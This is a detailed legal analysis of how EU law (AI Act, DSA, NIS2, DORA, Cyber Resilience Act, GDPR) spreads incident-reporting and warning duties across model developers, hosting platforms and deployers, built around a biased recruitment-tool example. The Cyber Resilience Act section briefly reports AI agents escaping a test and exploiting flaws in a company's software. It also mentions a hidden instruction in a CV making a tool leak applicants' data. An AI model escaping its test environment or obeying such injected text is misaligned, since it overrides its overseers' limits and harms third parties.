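| Deployer | For AI it uses itself | For AI it uses itself | For AI it uses itself |
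| Input supplier | Probably, if the customer's system is high-risk | Unclear | On a literal reading |

### Who owes information to whom

| Article | Who owes the duty | To whom | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25(2) | The original provider of a system that somebody else turns into a high-risk one | The new provider | Documentation, known failures, technical access |
| 25(4) | The high-risk system's provider and its input suppliers | Each other | A written agreement on information and help |
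| 53(1)(b) | The provider of a general-purpose model | Companies that build systems on it | Documentation of what the model can and cannot do |
| 55(1)(c) | The provider of a model with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Reports of serious incidents and possible remedies |
| 72 | The high-risk system's provider | None; it collects the information for its own use | Post-market monitoring |
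| 73 | The high-risk system's provider | The national market surveillance authority | Reports of serious incidents |

Article 25(2) could affect a platform that sees itself as IONOS does. If a customer turned the platform's general-purpose system into a recruitment tool, the customer would become the provider of a high-risk system, and the platform would have to cooperate with it. Since July 2026 the article has specified that this cooperation includes telling the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes" and giving it access for tests. The platform could avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. IONOS's compliance guide would hardly support a claim to have done so, since it describes how customers can use the hub for high-risk purposes such as employment.

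Under Article 53(1)(b), a model's provider has to keep documentation up to date and offer it without waiting for a request. The Commission's list of what to document includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications, integration requirements and training data. This would tell a developer building on the model how to connect to it. The documentation might also describe a weakness the provider already knew about, but it isn't designed to alert developers to new ones. The article doesn't oblige the hosting platform to forward updates.

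Monitoring under Article 72 has the same weakness from S's side. S has to collect data on how its tool performs throughout the tool's lifetime, and Schnurr points out that other companies may hold some of that data. The Act also requires providers to keep the logs that are under their control, but a firm that reaches a model through an API typically cannot see logs at the model's end. P's logs might show exactly when S's requests began going to the new version, but S would need an agreement to see them.

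Article 73 requires S to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, with shorter limits for deaths and for disruption of critical infrastructure. S must also investigate the incident and cooperate with the authorities. Schnurr notes that Article 73 imposes no such duty on the other companies in the chain, so S can demand help from P or M only under Article 25(4).

Providers of models with systemic risk can follow the Commission's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to send the AI Office a first report within two days if a model's involvement in an incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They also promise to tell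 users and downstream companies how to report incidents to them. Platforms could report incidents this way, but the Code doesn't require them to.

### Models without systemic risk

In a paper for CERRE, Meyers and colleagues identified a gap in the AI Act's incident-reporting duties. The Act requires incident reports from providers of high-risk systems and of models with systemic risk. Providers of other general-purpose models must document their models but have no duty to track what goes wrong after release.

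The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, although the Commission can also designate a smaller model. Training M's 70-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so M would not have to report a serious incident to the AI Office. Training it on 30 trillion tokens would have taken 1.26 × 10²⁵ operations, and M would have to report the incident, even though the harm to the applicants would be the same.

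The Act requires less documentation for open-source models. A provider that publishes a model's weights under a genuinely free licence, without charging, does not have to document the model for authorities or downstream companies unless it has systemic risk. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, but neither would help anyone find a biased ranking. Under Recital 103, offering a model through an open repository does not in itself count as charging for it. A repository may therefore host a capable model whose developer does not have to give users documentation under Article 53(1)(b) or report incidents to anyone.

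Reporting a known serious incident takes far less work than the other duties in Article 55, which include model evaluations and cybersecurity. Those duties would be heavy for a university group, which is an argument for sparing small developers. But the size of a training run is a poor guide to how many people a recruitment tool will rank.

### The dispute over Article 25(4)

Read literally, Article 25(4) requires S to make a written agreement with everyone whose product goes into its tool, including M, P, any data supplier and perhaps a search engine that an agent consults. Schnurr, writing before the July amendment, thought this unworkable because S can't identify all these companies. He also worried that rules meant for high-risk systems would spread to the whole market for digital services, and that suppliers would withdraw useful products from areas such as medicine.

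Schnurr would therefore limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the high-risk system's provider "concerning that system". In the recruitment example, this could cover P but not M, the company that trained the model and knows most about it. M's information would then reach S only through P. Schnurr asks for official guidance on how far the duty should extend along the chain.

It is hard to tell which contracts would count. S has a contract with P, but it may be a standard cloud agreement that never mentions recruitment. S may also have accepted M's licence by clicking a box in P's catalogue. That licence is a direct contract with M, but it is not specifically about S's tool. P and M are both covered if standard terms are enough, but perhaps neither is if the contract has to mention the high-risk system.

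Schnurr would let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless their conduct showed that they knew of such a use and accepted it. Curation would then matter, because a platform that recommended a model for recruitment could not rely on a clause forbidding that use. Monitoring might matter too, since a platform that noticed thousands of CVs passing through an account and kept serving the customer could find it harder to deny knowing about the use. This could give platforms a legal reason not to monitor.

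The July amendment modestly supports Schnurr's opponents. Lawmakers added "AI model" to the list of inputs, which suggests that they wanted the rule to cover model developers. But the earlier text already excluded general-purpose models from the open-source exemption, which would have made no sense if the rule had never covered models. The new words may only confirm that it did, and they don't show how S should reach an agreement with a developer it has never dealt with. Schnurr's argument is stronger on feasibility, but his reading is harder to reconcile with the paragraph's aim of letting S comply fully with the Act, because it depends on P obtaining from M whatever S turns out to need.

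Under the amendment, breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) by "providers and operators" can also lead to fines under Article 99(4) of up to €15 million or, for larger companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more. The Act defines operators as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors, which leaves out input suppliers. If P only hosts M's model, it is doubtful that a regulator could fine P for refusing to sign. M can be fined because it is a provider, but on Schnurr's reading it may have no duty, which could leave S as the only company that has a duty and can be fined for breaching it.

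The protection of trade secrets is also unclear. Article 25's safeguard for intellectual property and confidential business information refers to paragraphs 2 and 3 but not paragraph 4. Recital 88 protects input suppliers' trade secrets, but a recital explains a law and cannot create a rule by itself. The AI Office may also recommend voluntary contract terms for these agreements, and it would be sensible to address the problem there.

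### Evidence of bias

Article 4a, added by the July amendment, lets providers and deployers process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, if this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This affects what companies may pass on when they investigate a fault. The article does not mention hosts, so P could rely on it only as a provider or deployer.

Companies that use Article 4a also may not give the sensitive data to anyone else, and they may use the article only when invented or anonymised data would not be enough. S therefore couldn't use it to send P or M a file of real applications that revealed applicants' health problems. The 200 pairs of invented CVs in the earlier example avoid both restrictions, so platforms have good reason to ask for test cases in that form.

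### Whom the AI Office can question, inspect and fine

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models within the European Commission. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a model's provider. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model and require access through an API or to the source code. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, it can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026, though providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

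All four articles apply to the provider of the model. If a platform only hosts another company's model, the Commission can ask the platform for help but can't use these powers to make it answer. An order to withdraw the model would also go to the provider, which would then have to get every platform to take it down. This should work if the provider is a large company that would suffer if it refused, but it is much less certain if the provider is a small developer outside the EU that has published its weights, since the open-source exemption also frees it from appointing a representative in the EU.

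Article 89 gives companies that build systems on a model the right to complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. A platform that only hosts the model doesn't have that right, although it could still write to the Office.

The July amendment gave the AI Office much stronger powers over some AI systems. It is now the sole supervisor when the same corporate group develops both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and regulated products. It also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. In these cases, its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff, and order a company to preserve data. They can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company cooperates.

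These powers would cover a cloud company that built a recruitment agent on its own model, and the company would have to report serious incidents with that agent to the AI Office. They would not normally cover IONOS, whose models come from other developers, or S, whose tool runs on M's model. National authorities supervise both. The amendment also gives the AI Office some general market surveillance powers from another regulation. But its main provisions on investigations and fines concern providers, deployers and operators, so a company that only hosts has good grounds to argue that they don't apply to it.

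### The ban on intimate and child-abuse imagery

Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban covers placing such a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to generate such material, or if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and repeatably generates it without significant technical changes. Article 99 allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the Act's prohibitions.

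According to the recital that explains the ban, providers that keep effective control of a system, "for instance through a platform or a web interface", may need ways to track and report misuse. The recital also lists content filters, abuse detection and a procedure for acting on complaints as possible safeguards. Hosting platforms already run these in some form. But the recital addresses platforms as providers, and the ban has no separate rule for a company that hosts somebody else's system.

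The creator of an image-editing demo like the unfiltered ones that Bouchaud and Semenzin found on Hugging Face could well be breaking the ban. Hugging Face is probably not the demo's provider, because it neither developed the demo nor put its name on it. Even if it is a distributor, meaning that it makes a system available after somebody else has placed it on the market, the ban does not cover it. The ban also may not apply to the LoRAs on Civitai, because a LoRA is a small add-on file that is part of a model and arguably not a system.

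The creator may have a defence too. Placing something on the market requires a commercial activity, even if the product is free, and a hobbyist might argue that there was none. The ban on use applies only to deployers, a term that excludes people acting in a purely personal capacity. Someone who uses AI at home to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image may be committing a crime under national law, but is probably not breaching the AI Act.

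For a cloud catalogue, the result depends on whether the platform provides an AI system or only hosts a model, a question IONOS answered for itself. If an image generator behind P's API is a system and P is its provider, P needs adequate safeguards now. If P only hosts a model, the ban applies to whoever builds an application with it. An unsure platform would be unwise to assume that it only hosts a model, because the fine is large compared with the cost of a filter.

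### When the duties begin

Nobody has to sign an agreement under Article 25(4) until the high-risk rules apply. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are part of regulated products. The July amendment postponed these rules, including Chapter III, Section 3, which contains Article 25 (European Commission, *Article 25*, consolidated text including the amendment).

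Articles 72 and 73 belong to a different chapter, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that lawmakers postponed include those that classify a system as high-risk, so these two articles probably do not apply to any system yet.

The high-risk rules may not apply to S even after December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, they cover a system that was already on the market only if its design changes significantly after that date. One sale before the deadline exempts later sales of the same unchanged product, though systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether a new version of M's model would count as a significant change in the design of S's tool. If it did, P could bring S under the high-risk rules by moving its customers to the new version.

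The Commission has not yet issued guidance on these questions. The Act requires it to issue guidelines on applying Article 25 but sets no deadline. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists planned guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and separate ones on substantial modification. According to the website humanxai (2026), a consultation in May 2026 invited suggestions for the value-chain guidelines. The Commission's guidance on post-market monitoring, including a template, is due by 2 September 2027.

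### Who owes what in the recruitment example

Suppose S finds the parental-leave fault in December 2026. M has to keep its documentation for S up to date, unless its model is open-source and has no systemic risk. If the model has systemic risk and the fault has already led to unlawful discrimination, M also has to report a serious incident to the AI Office once it learns of the discrimination. S and employer D have no high-risk duties yet. P does not have to warn anyone under the AI Act, even if it accepts that it is the provider of a system, because the duty to mark artificial text does not cover bias in a ranking.

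Suppose S launches the tool in January 2028. If D discovers that the tool has discriminated against mothers, D must immediately inform S and then the authorities. D would also have to inform P if P had sold the finished tool as a distributor, but P supplied only the model. S must report the incident, investigate it, correct the tool and inform its other clients. S needs test results from M and logs from P, and how much it gets depends on its agreements under Article 25(4). On Schnurr's reading, S may have an agreement only with P, in which case P would have to get the test results from M.

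P has 39 other customers on the same version. Suppose 11 of them also run high-risk systems. P might have promised to pass on newly discovered faults to these 11, if they asked for this in their agreements. The other 28 use the model for purposes that the Act does not class as high-risk, so Article 25(4) does not entitle them to an agreement. Some of them may also be ranking people, for example to decide which customers get a discount. The AI Act does not require P or S to tell these 28 customers about the fault, and M's only duty towards them is to keep its documentation current.

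## Platforms under other EU law

Platform P also falls under EU laws for web hosts, sellers of goods and critical infrastructure. Some of these laws require reports within 24 hours. Lawmakers designed these laws for illegal posts, unsafe products and hacked networks, so they apply to a faulty or misused AI model only when the fault or misuse resembles one of those problems.

### The liability shield for hosts

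The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, is the EU's main law on online intermediaries. It defines hosting services as those that store information that users provide, at their request, including cloud computing, web hosting and file sharing (Council of the European Union, 2022).

Article 6 protects a host from liability for illegal material that users store, provided the host doesn't know about it. If somebody claims damages, the host must also have been unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent. A host that learns of illegal material keeps its protection only if it acts quickly to remove it or block access to it. Courts and authorities can still order a host to end an infringement.

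A host without this protection isn't automatically liable. It has to defend itself under the ordinary rules on fault and causation, as the law firm Matheson points out in *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*.

Article 8 prohibits any general obligation on intermediaries to monitor what they store or to look for signs of illegal activity. A law requiring Hugging Face to check every upload for every kind of illegality would conflict with it. But according to Matheson, an authority can require a host to block material that the authority has already identified as illegal, and equivalent material, because software can do this automatically. Article 8 also doesn't seem to rule out a law requiring a platform to pass on warnings it has already received, since forwarding a message involves no search.

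### Complaints and reports to the police

Article 16 requires every host to let anyone report a specific item as illegal through an electronic form or similar means. According to Allen & Overy's *Layer two providers of hosting services*, a notice gives the host actual knowledge if a diligent provider could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A link to a demo, with the prompt and the illegal image it produced, might meet that standard, but a complaint that a model "is dangerous" is unlikely to. The evidence packs that Gorwa and Veale recommend would therefore also help complainants write notices that a repository can't ignore without legal risk.

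Article 18 requires hosts to report suspected crimes that threaten somebody's life or safety. When a host becomes aware of information that raises such a suspicion, it must promptly tell the police or judicial authorities of the country concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. Examples in the recitals include child sexual abuse, human trafficking and terrorism. The duty covers past and future crimes and does not depend on a security breach. If P counts as a host and one of its reviewers reads prompts in which a customer plans to poison a relative, P must report the suspected crime.

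But the duty depends on the company becoming aware. If the customer has zero data retention and only software checks the prompts, employees might never see them. The DSA doesn't specify whether an unopened alert counts as awareness. The report goes only to the authorities. Article 18 doesn't require P to tell M, whose model helped the customer, or the other clouds where the same person may have accounts.

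### Repositories as online platforms

A host that also makes its users' material available to the public is an "online platform" and has further duties. Hugging Face appears to accept this description, since the copy of its content policy kept by ConductAtlas offers EU users out-of-court dispute settlement under the DSA, which requires this only of online platforms. A company that only supplies the servers behind someone else's website is not an online platform.

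Under the recitals, material that requires registration is still public if the site admits everyone automatically, but not if a person decides whom to admit. An uploader who approves each download request by hand could therefore share a questionable model with hundreds of people without "disseminating it to the public". The ordinary duties of a host would still apply to that model.

Online platforms must handle complaints about their moderation decisions, prioritise notices from officially recognised organisations ("trusted flaggers"), and suspend users who frequently post obviously illegal content. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets are largely exempt. Civitai was probably small enough to qualify for this exemption in 2023.

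Article 32 is the closest the DSA comes to a duty to warn users. It applies to larger platforms on which consumers can buy from traders. If such a platform learns that a trader has sold an illegal product or service, it must tell consumers who bought it in the previous six months that it was illegal, who the trader was and how they can seek redress, as far as it has their contact details. For example, a platform would have to warn consumers if a trader had sold them an illegal app for undressing people in photographs. The duty would not cover the 40 firms that use M's faulty version, because they are businesses.

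The heaviest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which have to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society. Gorwa and Veale point out that even a very influential repository may fall short of that number, since a much smaller group of developers brings its models to the public. GitHub claimed only 11 to 12 million monthly users in the EU in August 2023.

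heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* reported that the European Commission had opened a procedure against X over its integration of Grok, the AI model that had produced sexual images, including some of minors. The Commission could act because X is large enough to have been designated a very large platform under the DSA. It has less direct power over a smaller repository that hosts a model with the same abilities. Brandstätter (2026), in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*, reported that the Commission was examining the findings about Hugging Face's demos and had pointed to the DSA and the AI Act. Unless the Commission designates Hugging Face as a very large platform, national authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing the DSA against the company.

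### Can a model be illegal content?

The DSA defines illegal content as information that breaks EU or national law, either in itself or through its connection with an activity such as the sale of a product. Under the recitals, the form of the information doesn't matter. A model's weights are numbers in a file, so storing them is storing information, but it is harder to decide when they are illegal.

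The clearest case for treating a model like illegal material is one that has memorised such material and reproduces it in response to a simple prompt. Gorwa and Veale argue that if the law treated the model differently from the material itself, people could share child abuse images or pirated books without liability by putting them inside a model. They concede that there must be some threshold for how simple the prompting is, and a model that yields an illegal text only after thousands of carefully designed prompts probably wouldn't meet it.

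Whether a model that creates new material is illegal content under the DSA depends on the particular law. British law on child abuse images covers data "capable of conversion" into an indecent image that looks like a photograph, and Gorwa and Veale have no doubt that some generative models would fall under it. The United Kingdom is no longer in the EU, but if an EU country passed a similar law, a model that broke it would be illegal content there under the DSA. Other laws prohibit an image but don't mention the tool that made it. Gorwa and Veale ask, without answering, whether a model becomes equivalent to such an image once somebody publishes a prompt that produces it, or as soon as the model is able to produce it.

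The AI Act's ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent could also affect hosting platforms through the DSA. The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* argued in July that the ban is misdirected because it targets apps, while the models behind them remain available on Hugging Face. The article also gives the opposing view that a repository doesn't build these tools or sell them for this purpose, and that blaming the host would implicate GitHub and every cloud company too. But the DSA's recitals treat an offer to sell a non-compliant product as illegal content, and by the same reasoning a hosted demo that breaks the ban is probably illegal content too. Someone could report the demo under Article 16, and Hugging Face would risk losing its liability protection if it left the demo online.

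This works less well for a bare model, because the ban may not cover a LoRA, and a complaint about one would then have to rely on national law. It doesn't work at all for the parental-leave fault. Discrimination in hiring is illegal, but M's weights are lawful software with many harmless uses. Even if a court disagreed, P would have to remove the model, which would leave S with a broken tool and possibly no explanation.

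### Is a managed model service a neutral host?

The liability exemption for hosting covers companies that store material neutrally. A company loses the exemption if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of or control over the material. For a managed model service, the exemption may apply differently to the weights, the prompts and the model's outputs.

If a developer puts its model in a platform's catalogue, sets the price and supplies the description, the developer looks like an ordinary user of a hosting service. If the platform chooses an open-weight model and adds it to the catalogue itself, the platform has supplied the material, and the liability exemption for hosting doesn't cover a host's own material. Hosting also means storing information at the user's request. A platform that keeps customers' prompts for 30 days to check for abuse stores them for its own purposes, so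 the exemption may not cover that storage.

A platform's status as an intermediary under the Digital Services Act (DSA) is most doubtful for the answers that models generate. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) explains that an intermediary handles information its users provide, whereas a user of generative AI provides only the prompt and the system generates the rest. The article concerns chatbots such as Grok, but the argument applies equally to models offered through an API. Javadi and colleagues raised a similar doubt in 2020, before the DSA, because a cloud company that offers models for making predictions and decisions does more than store files.

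Two judgments in 2026 weakened the position of active hosts. Coyote System, a French company, runs a driving app that relays users' alerts about roadside police checks. In its press release on the company's case, *Information society services* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained that a company controls information if its algorithm determines whether, how and in what order of priority to pass it on. Such a company can't claim the exemption, even if no employee has seen the information. Matheson notes that ordinary indexing and recommendations remain compatible with neutrality.

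The other case, *AGCOM v Google Ireland*, began when Italy's communications regulator fined Google over gambling videos on YouTube. The videos came from five creators in YouTube's programme for sharing advertising revenue. Before accepting a creator into the programme, YouTube examined the channel's main theme, its most viewed and newest videos, and its metadata. The Court held that this examination gave YouTube knowledge of the channel's essential content, so it couldn't rely on the exemption. A cloud company that tests a developer's model before agreeing to sell it and share the revenue is in a somewhat similar position. Microsoft, for instance, evaluates the models it sells directly.

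Both judgments interpreted the e-Commerce Directive of 2000. The DSA took over that directive's hosting exemption, but the Court may not read the newer law the same way. If it does, P would probably be a host for files that customers store on its machines, but not for the answers its models generate. Matheson adds that under the Coyote judgment, a company outside the exemption also can't invoke the ban on general monitoring. Lawmakers might therefore have more freedom to impose monitoring on a managed model service than on a repository or a compute provider.

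A Verfassungsblog article proposes that providers of generative AI accept the DSA's duties on complaints and risk assessment in exchange for a host's protection from liability for illegal output. The article concedes that the DSA is not a good fit. It supports the proposal partly because the AI Act makes providers manage risk in the model but not in every application built on it, and some safeguards, such as a warning to a distressed user, have to appear in the application.

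### The incentive not to look

In 2020 Javadi and colleagues warned that cloud companies might prefer to "play dumb", because not monitoring their customers let them avoid two problems under the e-Commerce Directive. A company that monitored its customers could lose its neutral status, and if it found something illegal, it had to act quickly or face liability.

Lawmakers partly addressed this with Article 7 of the DSA. A host doesn't lose the exemption solely because it investigates voluntarily, diligently and in good faith to find and remove illegal content, or because it takes measures to comply with the law. The e-Commerce Directive had no such rule. P can therefore run classifiers for child abuse images without a court treating that alone as proof that P is no longer neutral.

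Despite Article 7, a platform that finds illegal content and leaves it up may be liable for it. Suppose a repository hosts 20 illegal models that nobody has complained about. If its staff never look, the company has no knowledge of the models and keeps its protection for all 20. If they find 15, remove 14 at once and wrongly decide that the last one is lawful, the company may be liable for that one. Article 7 protects it for the five they missed, but not searching would still have been legally safer. The company may search anyway to protect its reputation, to satisfy payment processors or because its staff think it is right.

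The protection is also narrower than the monitoring that AI platforms do. Article 7 covers searches for illegal content and measures needed to comply with the law. When P tests a model for bias, looks for jailbreaks that produce lawful but dangerous advice, or measures how often a customer calls a face-recognition service, it may not be looking for illegal content. Article 7 also only preserves an existing exemption, so it doesn't help a managed model service that doesn't qualify as a host.

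Platforms could also have difficulty showing diligence. Under the recitals, companies should use reliable automated tools that limit errors as far as possible, and should protect users against unjustified removal. At the error rates assumed earlier, there are about a thousand false alerts for each real one. A platform that automatically cut off every flagged customer would struggle to call that diligent, so it needs some human review, which is the part of monitoring customers most dislike.

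The *AGCOM* judgment renews the worry that platforms that choose their business partners could lose the hosting exemption by examining content. RPC's *The hosting defence* explains that the exemption failed even if YouTube examined the channels only to verify that creators met its own rules, and regardless of whether people or software did the examining. A court might distinguish this commercial vetting from the safety checks that Article 7 protects. But a cloud company normally tests a model for safety and commercial quality at the same time, so its lawyers can't yet be sure whether Article 7 protects those tests.

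### Orders under product law

Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 gives national market surveillance authorities power to deal with unsafe or non-compliant products. The AI Act extends the regulation to AI systems by treating them as products. Gorwa and Veale noticed early that this would let AI regulators reach intermediaries that have no role of their own in the AI Act.

Article 7 of the regulation requires online service providers, when an authority asks in a specific case, to help it remove or reduce the risk from a product that is or was offered for sale through their services. If a product poses a serious risk and no other effective measure is available, Article 14 allows the authority to order the removal of content that refers to the product, or to require an explicit warning to users when they visit the site. If nobody complies, the authority can require online service providers to restrict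 access to the site.

An authority could use these powers to require a warning on the page of a demo or of an agent in P's catalogue. The powers are limited as a way to spread risk information, because P doesn't have to tell anyone about a risk until the authority asks, and the authority can't ask about a risk it hasn't heard of. Another limit is that the AI Act's extension covers systems but not models. An authority that learned of the parental-leave fault could act against S's recruitment tool, but it would have more trouble ordering P to display a warning beside M's model, where the other 39 firms would see it.

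Gorwa and Veale expected a "head-on collision" if product law treated repositories as distributors, because distributors have to check products, while hosts have no general duty to monitor. The final AI Act does not change the liability rules in the Digital Services Act. This avoids an open contradiction but doesn't settle how much a repository would have to check if it were the distributor of a million demos.

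### Security incidents at cloud providers

The NIS2 Directive is the EU's main cybersecurity law for essential services and other important companies. It covers medium-sized and larger cloud providers, along with data centres, online marketplaces and social networks. A platform that only hosts models doesn't obviously fit any of these categories, but one that also rents out computing power, as Hugging Face does, probably counts as a cloud provider for that part of its business. NIS2 takes effect through national laws, and many countries missed the October 2024 deadline to pass them.

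A company must report significant incidents to the national cybersecurity authority or to its computer security incident response team (CSIRT), the public body that helps companies deal with attacks. An incident is an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. It is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the company, or considerable damage to others.

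Suppose P discovers a significant intrusion at 9 a.m. on Monday. It must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, including whether it suspects a malicious act, and a fuller notification with a first assessment by 9 a.m. on Thursday. Within a month of that notification, it must send a final report on the cause and the remedies. Under Article 23, notifying doesn't in itself increase P's liability, which removes one reason not to report.

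The Commission set thresholds for cloud providers in an implementing regulation of October 2024. An incident is significant if it causes a complete outage of more than 30 minutes, or a partial outage of more than an hour that affects over 5% of the provider's users in the EU or over a million of them, whichever is fewer. If all of P's 5,000 customers were in the EU and P counted each as one user, the user threshold would be 250. An incident is also significant if a suspected malicious act compromises the confidentiality or integrity of data. The July break-in at Hugging Face would meet this criterion, if the affected service falls under NIS2.

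P normally wouldn't have to report misuse of a hosted model. If a fraudster pays for an account and has a model write scam emails, P's systems are still working as intended. P also wouldn't have to report the parental-leave fault, in which a model marked down mothers for three months, because nobody tampered with M's model or the applicants' data. It would, however, have to report that its service was down for 31 minutes. Stolen access keys are a borderline case. The thief has gained unauthorised access to a customer's account, but not by breaking into P, and whether P must report it probably depends on whether the thief could also reach the customer's data.

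NIS2 also requires P, where appropriate, to tell its customers about significant incidents that are likely to affect its service. If a significant cyber threat could affect customers, P must also tell them what they can do about it, even before any incident. These duties cover only cybersecurity, but if P learned of a way to make agents leak their users' passwords, it might well have to warn the customers who run such agents.

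Companies can also voluntarily report near misses and less serious incidents, and NIS2 encourages them to exchange information about threats and attackers' methods. Cloud providers could use such exchanges to share details of an account that uses AI models to write malware. The exchanges would be a poor basis for sharing details of an account that makes sexual deepfakes, because deepfakes threaten people rather than networks.

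### Banks and their cloud suppliers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, addresses the dependence of banks, insurers and other financial firms on computer systems. A firm must report a major incident to its supervisor within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due 72 hours after the first report, and a final one a month later. If the incident affects clients' financial interests, the firm must also tell those clients.

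Under DORA, the cloud company has no equivalent duty to report incidents to a supervisor. Its obligations come mostly from its contract with the bank, which must require the company to help with incidents related to the service. If the service supports a critical function, the contract must also require the company to report developments that could materially affect its ability to deliver what it promised.

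DORA also allows the three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets to oversee suppliers that are critical to the financial system. In November 2025 they designated 19 such suppliers, including European subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The authority in charge of a supplier can demand documents, inspect premises and make recommendations, and can impose daily penalties if the supplier withholds information. So a European regulator can already question the companies behind three of the largest model catalogues, though only about risks to financial firms' computer systems.

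Suppose a bank uses a model from P's catalogue to assess loan applications, and a new version starts to reject people who could easily repay. This is not an incident under DORA, which defines one as an unplanned event that compromises the security of computer systems. If an attacker had changed the weights on P's servers and caused the same harm to applicants, there would be an incident, and the bank would have to report it if it was major.

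### Exploited vulnerabilities

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software products. Most of it applies from December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report when they learn that a malicious actor is exploiting a vulnerability in their product or that a severe incident has affected its security. They notify a national CSIRT and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single online platform.

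The early warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available for a vulnerability, or a month after the fuller notification for a severe incident. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and tell them how to protect themselves. The duty covers products already on the market.

JFrog's Artifactory, whose flaws OpenAI's agents exploited in July, is commercial software of the type the Act covers. If the same thing happened today, JFrog would have to consider whether agents that had escaped from a test were a "malicious actor". JFrog would be wise to report the incident and leave that question to the authorities.

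A hosting platform is often not the manufacturer. According to the recitals, merely hosting software on an open repository does not count as making it available on the market, so Hugging Face would not have to report a flaw in a model someone else uploaded. A stand-alone cloud service is generally not a product, and NIS2 covers its security instead. The Act is most likely to apply to P because of software that customers install, such as a toolkit that connects their applications to P's models. A developer that sells downloadable weights may be a manufacturer, but volunteers who publish a model without commercial activity are not.

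The reporting duty also covers only vulnerabilities that an attacker can exploit. If a hidden instruction in a CV made S's tool send out other applicants' data, the flaw would plausibly qualify. A jailbreak is less certain to qualify, because the person tricking the model is usually an authorised customer using their own account. A bias against parents would not qualify because it isn't a vulnerability.

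From December 2027 the Act will also require a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. If S sold its tool as installable software and found a security flaw in M's downloaded weights, it would have to inform M, assuming that weights count as a component. P would be involved only if it maintained part of the software.

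### What P may read and pass on

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes between a controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, who handles the data on the controller's behalf. Employer D decides to rank its applicants, so D is a controller. S and P are normally processors for that purpose. A processor may use the data only on the controller's documented instructions.

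When P scans job applications for signs of abuse, it does so for its own purposes. Javadi and colleagues conclude that a cloud company is probably the controller for its own monitoring and needs its own legal basis. For ordinary personal data, P could argue that it has a legitimate interest in preventing misuse. But CVs often contain sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation, which requires a stronger justification. Javadi and colleagues think explicit consent would often be the only one available, but P would have to read the applications to find out whom to ask.

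That is a strict reading. The cloud companies routinely scan prompts, which suggests that they interpret the law less strictly. Javadi and colleagues also suggest that a law expressly requiring monitoring for reasons of substantial public interest, with proper safeguards, could provide the legal basis that platforms lack.

P has much more freedom with information that doesn't identify anyone. Javadi and colleagues consider aggregate figures, such as request rates, unlikely to be personal data. P can therefore count how many requests each company sends to the new version of M's model and contact those companies. Data protection law is thus a weak excuse for not telling them about the parental-leave fault.

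The Court's *Russmedia* judgment of December 2025 concerned a classified advertising site that had published a woman's personal data in an advertisement she had not placed. As Agence Europe's *CJEU rules that an advertising website can be held responsible* reported, the Court held that the site played an active role in processing the data and had to comply with the GDPR, including by checking advertisements before publication. According to Matheson, a company can't use the hosting exemption to escape these duties. A repository that publishes a page offering a sexual model of a named woman could face the same argument. Under *Russmedia*, a platform may be liable for not examining its users' content, even though it may lose its protection under *AGCOM* if it does.

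The GDPR has its own warning system for data breaches. A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay, and the controller must tell the data protection authority within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If somebody stole applications from P's machines, P would tell S, S would tell D, and D would tell the authority. Schnurr prefers that warnings about AI risks follow the same route along the contracts. However, a breach means that somebody has lost, altered, disclosed or gained access to personal data without authorisation, so the system doesn't cover a fraudster's scam emails or an unfair ranking.

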